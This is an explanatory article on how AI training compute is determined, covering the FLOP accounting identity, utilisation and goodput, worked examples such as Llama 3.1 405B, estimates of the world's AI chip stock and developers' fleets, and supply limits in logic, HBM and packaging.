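# What determines the total compute available for training large AI models: chip production, electricity, chip efficiency and cluster losses

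## What decides how much compute a training run gets?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers do to set an AI model's parameters. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer starts with arbitrary values, feeds text or other data through the model in batches, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. One continuous computation of this kind is a training run. For a large model, it uses thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months.

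Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and attributed a significant part of the improvement in AI performance to that growth. It estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took around 2e25 operations (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). To reach such a total, a developer needs chips, electricity and money, and must keep the chips running long enough without too much waste.

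### Counting arithmetic

The amount of compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or of a cluster, which is a group of chips wired together to work on one job. A lot of writing on AI confuses the two units.

As a rule of thumb, a training run takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, also counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training, and 2 for running a finished model. In both cases it adds a term for attention, the part of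 a model that relates tokens to one another.

AI chips are processors built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 989e12 FLOP/s when each number is stored in 16 bits, which most people round to 1e15. The peak doubles with 8-bit numbers.

Newer chips are faster, so analysts count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, lists a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch now compares peak speeds for 8-bit numbers, whereas its 2024 study used 16-bit numbers. The choice rarely matters, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak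 speed of any chip. A more serious limitation is that H100e ignores memory, the bandwidth between memory and processor, and software quality. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is typically the bottleneck.

### The accounting identity

With those units, a run's compute is a product of five factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × goodput × duration

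*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives an older version that omits only goodput, and it suggests 30% as a reasonable default for utilisation. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with little communication between machines, rearranges the same relation to calculate training time from the FLOP a model requires.

Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOP utilisation), is the share of a cluster's peak speed, as given on the chips' data sheet, that goes into arithmetic the model requires. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, for memory or for one another. Some systems also discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, and a strict count of MFU excludes this repeated work. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which documents the training of a set of small models, cites 794.5e12 FLOP/s as the most that an H100 achieves in practice on matrix multiplication, the operation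 that dominates training. The practical maximum MFU for an H100 is therefore about 80%.

Goodput is the share of elapsed time in which the cluster makes progress that ends up in the finished model. When a chip fails, the whole job usually stops, restarts from the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and repeats the work it had done since. Definitions of goodput vary, so figures from different sources may not be comparable. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) calls the productive share of one job's time the "effective training time ratio" and uses "goodput" for the useful work a whole cluster does per unit of time. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), by Google engineers, defines goodput more broadly still, to also count the time a job spends waiting until all its chips are free at once.

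Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, is the usual worked example. It is no longer recent and is far from the largest run, but Meta published most of the inputs. Epoch multiplies 16,000 H100s by 1e15 FLOP/s each to get a peak of 1.6e19 FLOP/s. At a utilisation of about 0.4, the cluster delivers 6.4e18 FLOP/s. Over the 72-day run, or 6.2 million seconds, that comes to 4e25 FLOP.

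That calculation assumes a goodput of 1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that more than 90% of elapsed time went into useful training, and multiplying by 0.9 lowers the result to 3.6e25. Meta's own figure for its budget was 3.8e25. The rule of 6 gives a separate check. Meta had estimated from preliminary experiments that the best use of that budget was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and six times their product is 4.0e25. Meta also ran part of the training on 8,192 chips, so these figures should be expected to agree only to within about 10%.

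The same factors had quite different values in a newer run. The AI company Reflection trained its model Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s per chip, an average MFU of 18%, a goodput of 77% and a duration of 21.9 days for pretraining, the first stage of training. Multiplying these figures by the number of chips gives 3.6e24 FLOP. Beam is a sparse model, meaning that each token passes through only part of it, in this case 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters. The rule of 6 applies to those active parameters and, with 23.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3e24 FLOP.

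Meta's run used roughly ten times as much compute as Reflection's, although the peak speed of Reflection's cluster was about 86% of that of Meta's. Differences in chip count explain almost none of this gap. Duration accounts for a factor of 3.3 and utilisation for another 2.2, while goodput and raw speed account for the small remainder.

Reflection reports an average MFU of 18% for Beam and a second value, 21%, for when the run is at a steady speed. Only the 18% average should be combined with the 77% goodput, because Reflection counts the slow running after a restart as lower utilisation and not as lost goodput. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, and after a typical restart the chips took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their usual speed. Using 21% in the identity would leave out this loss and raise the result by about a sixth, to 4.2e24.

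### The same sum from the power side

Developers increasingly describe their capacity in gigawatts, and the identity works just as well from there:

training compute = power at the site × peak FLOP per joule of site power × utilisation × goodput × duration

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's FLOP/s per watt and its FLOP per joule are the same number. FLOP/s per watt of site power is harder to work out, because a site draws more power than its chips do. An H100 is rated to draw 700 watts, but its server also contains other processors, network equipment and fans, and the building needs cooling. Epoch AI calculated the server and network overhead from Nvidia's specification for a large H100 system, which draws 1.4 megawatts for 1,016 GPUs, or 1.96 times what the GPUs draw alone. For the building's overhead, it used power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power of a data centre divided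 by the power that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 is typical for AI data centres, and other data centres run at up to about 1.5. Multiplying 700 watts by 1.96 and by 1.2 gives about 1,650 watts per GPU, which Epoch rounds to 1,700.

At 1,700 watts per H100, Meta's 16,000 chips needed a site of about 27 megawatts, which equals the average consumption of some 23,000 American households. An H100 at that power delivers a peak of 5.9e11 FLOP per joule, so the site's peak was 1.6e19 FLOP/s, the same figure as in the first method. Applying the remaining factors again gives 4e25 FLOP. If the site had drawn its full capacity for all 72 days, the run would have used about 47 gigawatt-hours.

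A figure in gigawatts is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes. A gigawatt of power for the whole site runs about 590,000 H100s, while a gigawatt of rated chip power alone corresponds to 1.4 million.

Calculating compute from power also separates growth in electricity from improvement in chips. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about fourfold in each year. Capacity grew faster than power because the chips did about a third more arithmetic per joule each year.

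### Which factors cap the total and which multiply it

A developer needs chips, electricity to run them, and money to pay for both. The number of chips that can train a model is therefore the smallest of three numbers: the chips on hand, the chips the site can power, and the chips the budget can cover. So doubling whichever factor in the identity is easiest to double may add no compute, for example if a developer buys more chips than its site can power.

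Take an invented developer with 100,000 chips, electricity for 60,000 and money to install and run 80,000.

| Change | Chips on hand | Chips the site can power | Chips the budget covers | Chips that train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Twice the chips | 200,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Twice the money | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 | 60,000 |
| Twice the power | 100,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
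| Twice the power and the money | 100,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 |

Doubling the number of chips adds no compute, because there isn't enough power to run the extra ones. If the power supply doubles instead, compute rises by only a third before the budget becomes the limit.

Higher utilisation, higher goodput or a longer run, by contrast, increases compute whichever input is scarce. If engineers raise utilisation from 30% to 40%, compute goes up by a third in every row of the table. A run that lasts twice as long does twice the work on the same equipment, but Epoch thought runs of more than a year unlikely, because a developer locked into a long run cannot adopt better training methods that appear in the meantime.

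Better chips also increase the total, but only if they provide more compute per unit of whatever is scarce. If the developer in the first row switched to chips with twice the speed and twice the power draw, the site could run 30,000 instead of 60,000, and the total speed would not change. If chips were the scarce input, and electricity and money were plentiful, the same switch would double the compute. The relevant measure is FLOP per joule when power is the limit and FLOP per dollar when the budget is.

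In practice, the factors affect one another. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell from 430e12 to 400e12 FLOP/s, so doubling the number of chips raised total throughput by a factor of about 1.86. Which factor is scarce also depends on the time horizon. A developer cannot get a new power station built this year at any price, but Epoch judged that one willing to pay could arrange a large expansion of gas or solar power within three to five years.

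In a 2024 study, Epoch estimated the largest training run that each possible bottleneck would permit by 2030 and took the lowest estimate as the overall limit. Besides power and chips, it examined the supply of training data and the "latency wall", a limit on how much computation a run can do in a fixed time, however many chips it has, because some steps must happen in sequence and each takes a minimum time. Epoch found that power was the constraint most likely to limit training runs first.

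### World stock, developer's fleet, single run

Headlines about AI compute may refer to any of three quantities of very different size. The first is the compute stock, which counts every AI chip in the world, weighted by speed. Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, more than half of them that year. Sales overstate the compute in use because chips may sit uninstalled for some time after delivery.

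A developer's fleet is the part of the chip stock that it uses, whether or not it owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything from cloud providers, while Google owns a huge number of chips and allots only some to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, on 1.9 gigawatts of power. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, which means running finished models for users. The other half went to research and development, where experiments used more compute than final training runs, at least in 2024.

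A training run gets some part of the compute that remains. It may not use the whole cluster. Meta built a cluster of 24,000 GPUs and used at most 16,000 of them for Llama 3.1 405B. A model can also take more than one run. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GPUs, then used about 10,500 for about four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Most of the GPUs in this second stage generated attempts, while a minority updated parameters.

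The chip stock and a developer's fleet are measured in operations per second and a training run in total operations, so comparing them requires a duration. If OpenAI could have used its entire late-2025 fleet for one job at 40% utilisation, it would have taken about 15 hours to match the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. No developer could do this in practice, because the chips are spread over many sites and half of them are serving customers.

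## How much AI computing capacity exists, and how much goes to one training run?

If every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 had worked on one model for 100 days at 35% utilisation, the run would have used about 6e28 FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5e26, less than a hundredth as much. Most of the gap exists because the chips are divided among many companies, and each company also uses its chips for work other than training its biggest model. Idle hardware explains only a small part.

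### The compute stock and its growth

The figure of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of just over 15 million, which is still quoted. Most of the increase is one more quarter of sales, since Nvidia's accounts then ran only to October 2025 and Epoch puts sales up to the end of September at about 16 million. Measured by computing power, Nvidia designed over 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon designed most of the rest.

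Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly sales of computing power were growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin revenue by July 2026.

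If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle towards the same rate. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were sold that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add about 33 million, bringing the total to a little over 50 million by the end of the year. The partial data for 2026 fit this extrapolation reasonably well. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of its hardware findings, gives 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year as of November 2026. It also reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter.

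### Inferring the number of chips from money

Chip designers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so analysts mostly estimate sales from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, which totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides each quarter's revenue among Nvidia's chip models, relying mainly on what Nvidia's executives told investors, and then divides each model's share by an average price. For the first quarter of 2024, this method gives about 550,000 H100s and H200s at $25,000 each, with a 90% interval from 467,000 to 647,000.

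Nvidia later gave figures that can be used to check this estimate. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (mainly H100s and H200s) outside China, for $100 billion. You and colleagues put the revenue from those chips closer to $126 billion. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Huang was probably rounding, and some of the money may have paid for complete servers. Even so, the count for the world's best-documented AI chip is uncertain by up to a quarter.

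Estimating the number of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, takes an extra step because Google sells few of them and publishes neither volumes nor prices. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom AI chips, most of which went to Google, leaving about $12 billion for TPUs. You et al. estimate a price of about $12,000 per chip by adding up the newest TPU's manufacturing costs, between $4,600 and $5,500, and assuming that Broadcom keeps a gross margin of about 60%. One research firm put the price at $8,000, in which case the same revenue would have bought 50% more chips.

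The weakest estimate is the one for Amazon. You and colleagues thought that two campuses built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s, and arrived at 2.5 million. Amazon has since disclosed a much lower figure, 1.4 million deployed by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed. So even if the whole difference were an error and the world total of 20 million H100e still included it, that total would be too high by about 0.7 million H100e, or less than 4%.

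For Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch relies on other analysts' estimates. For the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, these range from about 300,000 to 653,000 units. Epoch chose 600,000 because the highest estimate was the most detailed. Using the lowest instead would reduce Epoch's estimate of the world's stock by about 1%, but its estimate of Huawei's output for the year by roughly 40%.

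Most of Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for a single chip extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the median. Independent errors partly cancel in the world total, but an error in the price used for Nvidia's main product would not. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, but old chips are a small part of the stock because it has been tripling every year.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

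An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, so it can hold a larger model or serve more users at once. Each still counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e), and Epoch doesn't separate them in its sales data.

The number format affects the estimate less than the uncertainty in the number of chips does. One Nvidia GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100e in Epoch's 8-bit comparison, and would be worth about 2.3 using the 16-bit peak that Reflection reported.

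In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Counting capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e) therefore understates how fast capacity for agentic inference has grown.

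### From chips sold to chips running

A vendor may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, before the servers are built, shipped, and then installed and tested in a data centre. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its installations took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks.

When the stock of AI chips triples in a year, it grows by about a third every quarter, so a delay of a few months between sale and use means that much of it is not yet running. If chips are switched on one quarter after they are sold, the stock running at the end of 2025 is everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If the delay is two quarters, the running stock is about 12 million, Epoch AI estimates. Nobody has good data on the typical delay, and this uncertainty of a third is probably larger than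 the uncertainty in total sales.

The delay between a chip's sale and its first use also varies. Many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 servers had to wait for months in early 2025 because the racks overheated, so an unusually large share of the chips sold in that period stood unused. Epoch AI argues that such a backlog can't last long without reducing sales, since customers have little reason to keep buying chips they can't install. Nvidia's continued growth is thus some evidence that most of its chips are switched on within a few months. Applying one average delay to all chips can also make the estimated number in use too low. If some chips start work at once while others wait a year, the ones that start quickly make up most of those running, and the average overstates their delay.

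### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta had about a tenth. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

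Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains models. Microsoft and Oracle rent much of their capacity to others, including OpenAI. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 served its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. Meta needs a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

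An AI developer can have much less computing capacity than its parent company owns. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million of Google's 5 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch assumes that 69% of Google's total was running, which leaves 3.4 million, and assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. It acknowledges that the 35% and 57% figures are largely guesswork.

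### What the leading developers can use

OpenAI's figure is firmer because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert this to chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and the network but not the building's cooling. The later GB200 uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which works out to about 830 watts per H100e. By this estimate, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

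The conversion from power to chips depends on what OpenAI's gigawatt figures include. Epoch gives a 90% chance that they cover only computing equipment and a 10% chance that they also cover the rest of the building, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the power-based estimate. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the spending-based estimate is about 506,000 H100e, almost a third higher than the power-based one.

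The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if it pays less for the Amazon and Google chips it relies on. Epoch widened its interval for Anthropic because of this discrepancy. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most secure of the five, because most of its chips are in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has described both in filings to investors.

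The estimates below are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column divides each median by the 16 million H100e that would have been running, assuming a one-quarter lag.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
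| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The median estimates total 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running stock. If a longer lag reduced the running stock to 12 million, the share would be about half, although the lag would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch derives from the chips their parent companies bought. Either way, others were probably using at least half of the world's AI compute. Epoch has no full breakdown of the rest, but says some of it probably goes to smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, and AI for images, video, biology, robotics and recommendations.

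These shares can change quickly, even without new chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a training cluster of about 280,000 H100e, from its competitor SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The world's capacity is growing more slowly than the leading developers' fleets have been, so those developers can keep up that pace only until they have taken over the capacity that others now use.

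### Serving users, experiments and final runs

Half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025, and that half amounted to roughly 900,000 H100e at the end of the year. The research share was higher in 2024, and most of it went to experiments. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which relies on press reports, most of the company's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor final training runs.

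Experiments take so much compute because a developer has to find out what works before committing to a large run, as Meta did before settling on the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Outsiders try to estimate the compute used in a model's final run, which does not include these experiments.

A developer also cannot freely move every chip that runs its models into research. Microsoft has served OpenAI's models to its own customers from Microsoft data centres, using chips that Epoch AI thinks could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Those chips are probably not included in the 1.74 million, and OpenAI may have had no say over their use.

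Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between the size of a company's chip fleet and the compute used in one training run. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold that year, so a chip shortage is unlikely to explain the decrease. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more by extending reinforcement learning on a smaller model than by pretraining a larger one.

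Reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam took about 294,000 GPU-days, more than twice the 135,000 used for pretraining. The ratio in FLOP is probably lower, because most of those GPUs were generating attempts, and a chip that generates text one token at a time usually spends much of its time waiting for memory. A developer may therefore commit more chips to a model than its FLOP total would suggest. Reinforcement learning also makes it less useful to count training and inference separately, since generating an attempt for the model to learn from is much the same computation as answering a user.

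### One run against one fleet

Suppose that OpenAI had put its whole fleet of late 2025 on one model for 100 days. With 1.7 million H100e at 1e15 FLOP/s each, a utilisation of 35%, no lost time and 8.64 million seconds, the run would have reached

1.7e6 × 1e15 × 0.35 × 8.64e6 ≈ 5e27 FLOP.

That is about ten times the estimate for Grok 4, which was the largest published for any single model as of September 2025. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in 2026. OpenAI needed half of the fleet to serve users, leaving 2.6e27. If final training runs used a third of that, and all of it went to one model, that model would get about 9e26. The one-third share is an assumption, chosen only to fit the finding that experiments used more compute than final runs in 2024. Still, serving users and running experiments can explain most of the gap between 5e27 and the Grok 4 estimate.

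Timing also explains part of the gap. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so its training used chips that were running by the middle of that year. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate through 2025, it had about 820,000 H100e at mid-year, less than half its December total.

Location also limits the size of a training run, because developers have usually trained a model on chips that are close together, and OpenAI's chips are spread over many data centres. The largest single site in the spring of 2025 was Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100e. At 35% utilisation, it would have needed 83 days to do 5e26 FLOP, so Grok 4's training compute is about what one would expect if xAI gave most of its main site to one model for a few months. This calculation shows only that the numbers are consistent, and xAI may have trained the model differently. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site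 has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, so this limit is rising about as fast as the world's total stock of computing capacity.

Developers don't always use all of a site's chips for one training run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train its leading models, but trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000. Behemoth was the largest model Meta disclosed in 2025, though Meta never released it.

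It is hard to tell whether the largest training runs of 2026 have moved closer to the size of a fleet. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a run finished in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5e27 FLOP. But Epoch has had little data on closed models since early 2025, and there appears to be no public estimate for any of the closed frontier models released in 2026. After GPT-5, the trend alone is weak evidence about any one of them.

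## What goes into an AI chip, and which input is scarce now?

The world's stock of AI computing power can grow only as fast as factories make new chips. An AI chip packages logic dies, which do the arithmetic, together with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Logic dies, memory and packaging each have their own production lines, and whichever is scarcest limits the number of finished chips. In late 2024 that was packaging. By autumn 2026 the worst shortages were in memory and 3 nm logic wafers, and packaging was still in short supply.

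### From wafer to server

A factory makes logic dies by building up transistors and wiring layer by layer on a silicon wafer 300 mm across, then cutting the wafer into dies. Most logic dies for AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other companies' designs and has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processes. Names such as 5 nm and 3 nm (N5 and N3 at TSMC) label successive process generations and no longer refer to any length on the chip. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use variants of the 5 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that a finished wafer costs about $17,500 at 5 nm and $20,000 at 3 nm.

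Some dies on every wafer don't work. The share that pass testing is the yield, and it falls as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, so

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²).

With one defect per 20 cm², a 1 cm² phone chip would have a yield of 95%, and an 8 cm² AI die would have a yield of 67%. Designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part. Epoch AI uses yields of roughly 50% to 85% for advanced logic.

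SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory dies, typically eight or twelve high, and connecting them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base. Interposers are also cut from 300 mm wafers, so analysts count packaging capacity in wafers per month. According to TecnoAndroid (2026), an Italian technology site, wafers from TSMC's Arizona site go to Taiwan by air for packaging because all of the company's packaging capacity is there.

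Packaging has its own yield, and failures are expensive because the logic and memory already in the package are lost too. Epoch AI uses 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the version in Hopper chips and Google's TPUs, and somewhat less for CoWoS-L, the newer version in Blackwell. The number of logic wafers a designer needs is therefore

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × logic yield × packaging yield).

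Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, 70% of them work, each chip needs two working dies, and 95% of chips survive packaging. One wafer then gives about 20 chips instead of the 30 it would give without losses, and a million chips take 50,000 wafers.

In its study of 2025 production, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The memory has to be ready by the time packaging starts. A more detailed version of Epoch AI's method uses 10 weeks for logic because it counts from when the wafer is finished. TSMC then spends one to four weeks testing and cutting the wafer before packaging. After packaging, the chips go through final testing and are assembled into servers with processors, network equipment and cooling. There is a further delay before a customer switches the chips on.

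### How much of each input AI chips use

For its 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of logic, HBM and CoWoS went into chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. To estimate demand, it added the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to its own estimates of chip sales, then used each chip's specifications to convert the total into wafers and memory.

The researchers estimated the supply of each input differently. For logic, they divided TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer and scaled up to include other manufacturers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, they started from Micron's statements about the size of the market and got $31.6 billion. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so they took analysts' figures for each year-end and drew a straight line between them, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers.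 Each total covers the months when chips shipped in 2025 would have used that input.

Nearly all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It drew a random value for each price, yield, lag and capacity from a plausible range, calculated the shares, and repeated this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval around it.

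The four designers took more than 90% of both CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Epoch AI's more detailed version gives about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for advanced logic.

The four used 12% of the logic supply, so they could have doubled their use if other customers had given up about a seventh of theirs. Phone and PC makers buy a lot of advanced logic, and AI designers could outbid them for it. The four already used 90% of HBM, so taking the rest would have given them only 11% more, and any further growth had to wait for new production lines. This is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a "softer constraint" in those years, even though TSMC's advanced factories were already busy.

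A high share doesn't by itself prove a shortage. HBM and CoWoS go almost exclusively into AI chips, so the four designers would have a large share even if some production lines were idle. The evidence for a shortage is stronger for HBM, because all three makers had sold out.

Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in the study. It infers the number of chips from revenue, and takes die sizes, yields and packages per wafer from analysts and the press, because the companies don't disclose them. It also has to guess what Nvidia's and AMD's inventories contain. It leaves out any inventories that Google and Amazon hold, which probably makes their shares slightly too low. The simulation draws each quantity independently, so the interval would be too narrow if several inputs were wrong in the same direction.

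Outside estimates give some idea of how large the errors are. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 52,000. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google's TPUs, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, a figure that may include chips for other customers. Errors of this size matter when comparing one designer with another, but they are too small to explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

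### From packaging to memory

The quarterly figures show that the bottleneck moved away from CoWoS during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC expanded capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. The 99% is approximate, because many runs of the simulation put the designers' use that quarter above total supply, which is impossible.

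By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM rose, from between 64% and 68% throughout 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. This was partly because US export controls had largely removed Chinese buyers from the market. But American demand was also growing fast, because each new chip carried more memory. The B300, the later Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in the H100.

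This growth also made HBM by far the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component cost rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, when packaging was 15%, logic 13%, and everything else about 10%. Errors in the component prices used could, at worst, put the 63% as low as 54% or as high as 73%. From the H100 to the B300, memory per chip grew 3.6-fold while the number of large logic dies only doubled.

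HBM also takes up a lot of factory capacity, because it needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The vertical wires and a much wider data connection than ordinary memory has take up part of each HBM die. Stacking adds losses, because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack of good dies. If a stack had twelve joints and each succeeded 99% of the time, about 11% of stacks would fail.

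Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to reach nearly four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at speeds that memory makers have trouble reaching with acceptable yields, which reduces the usable supply further.

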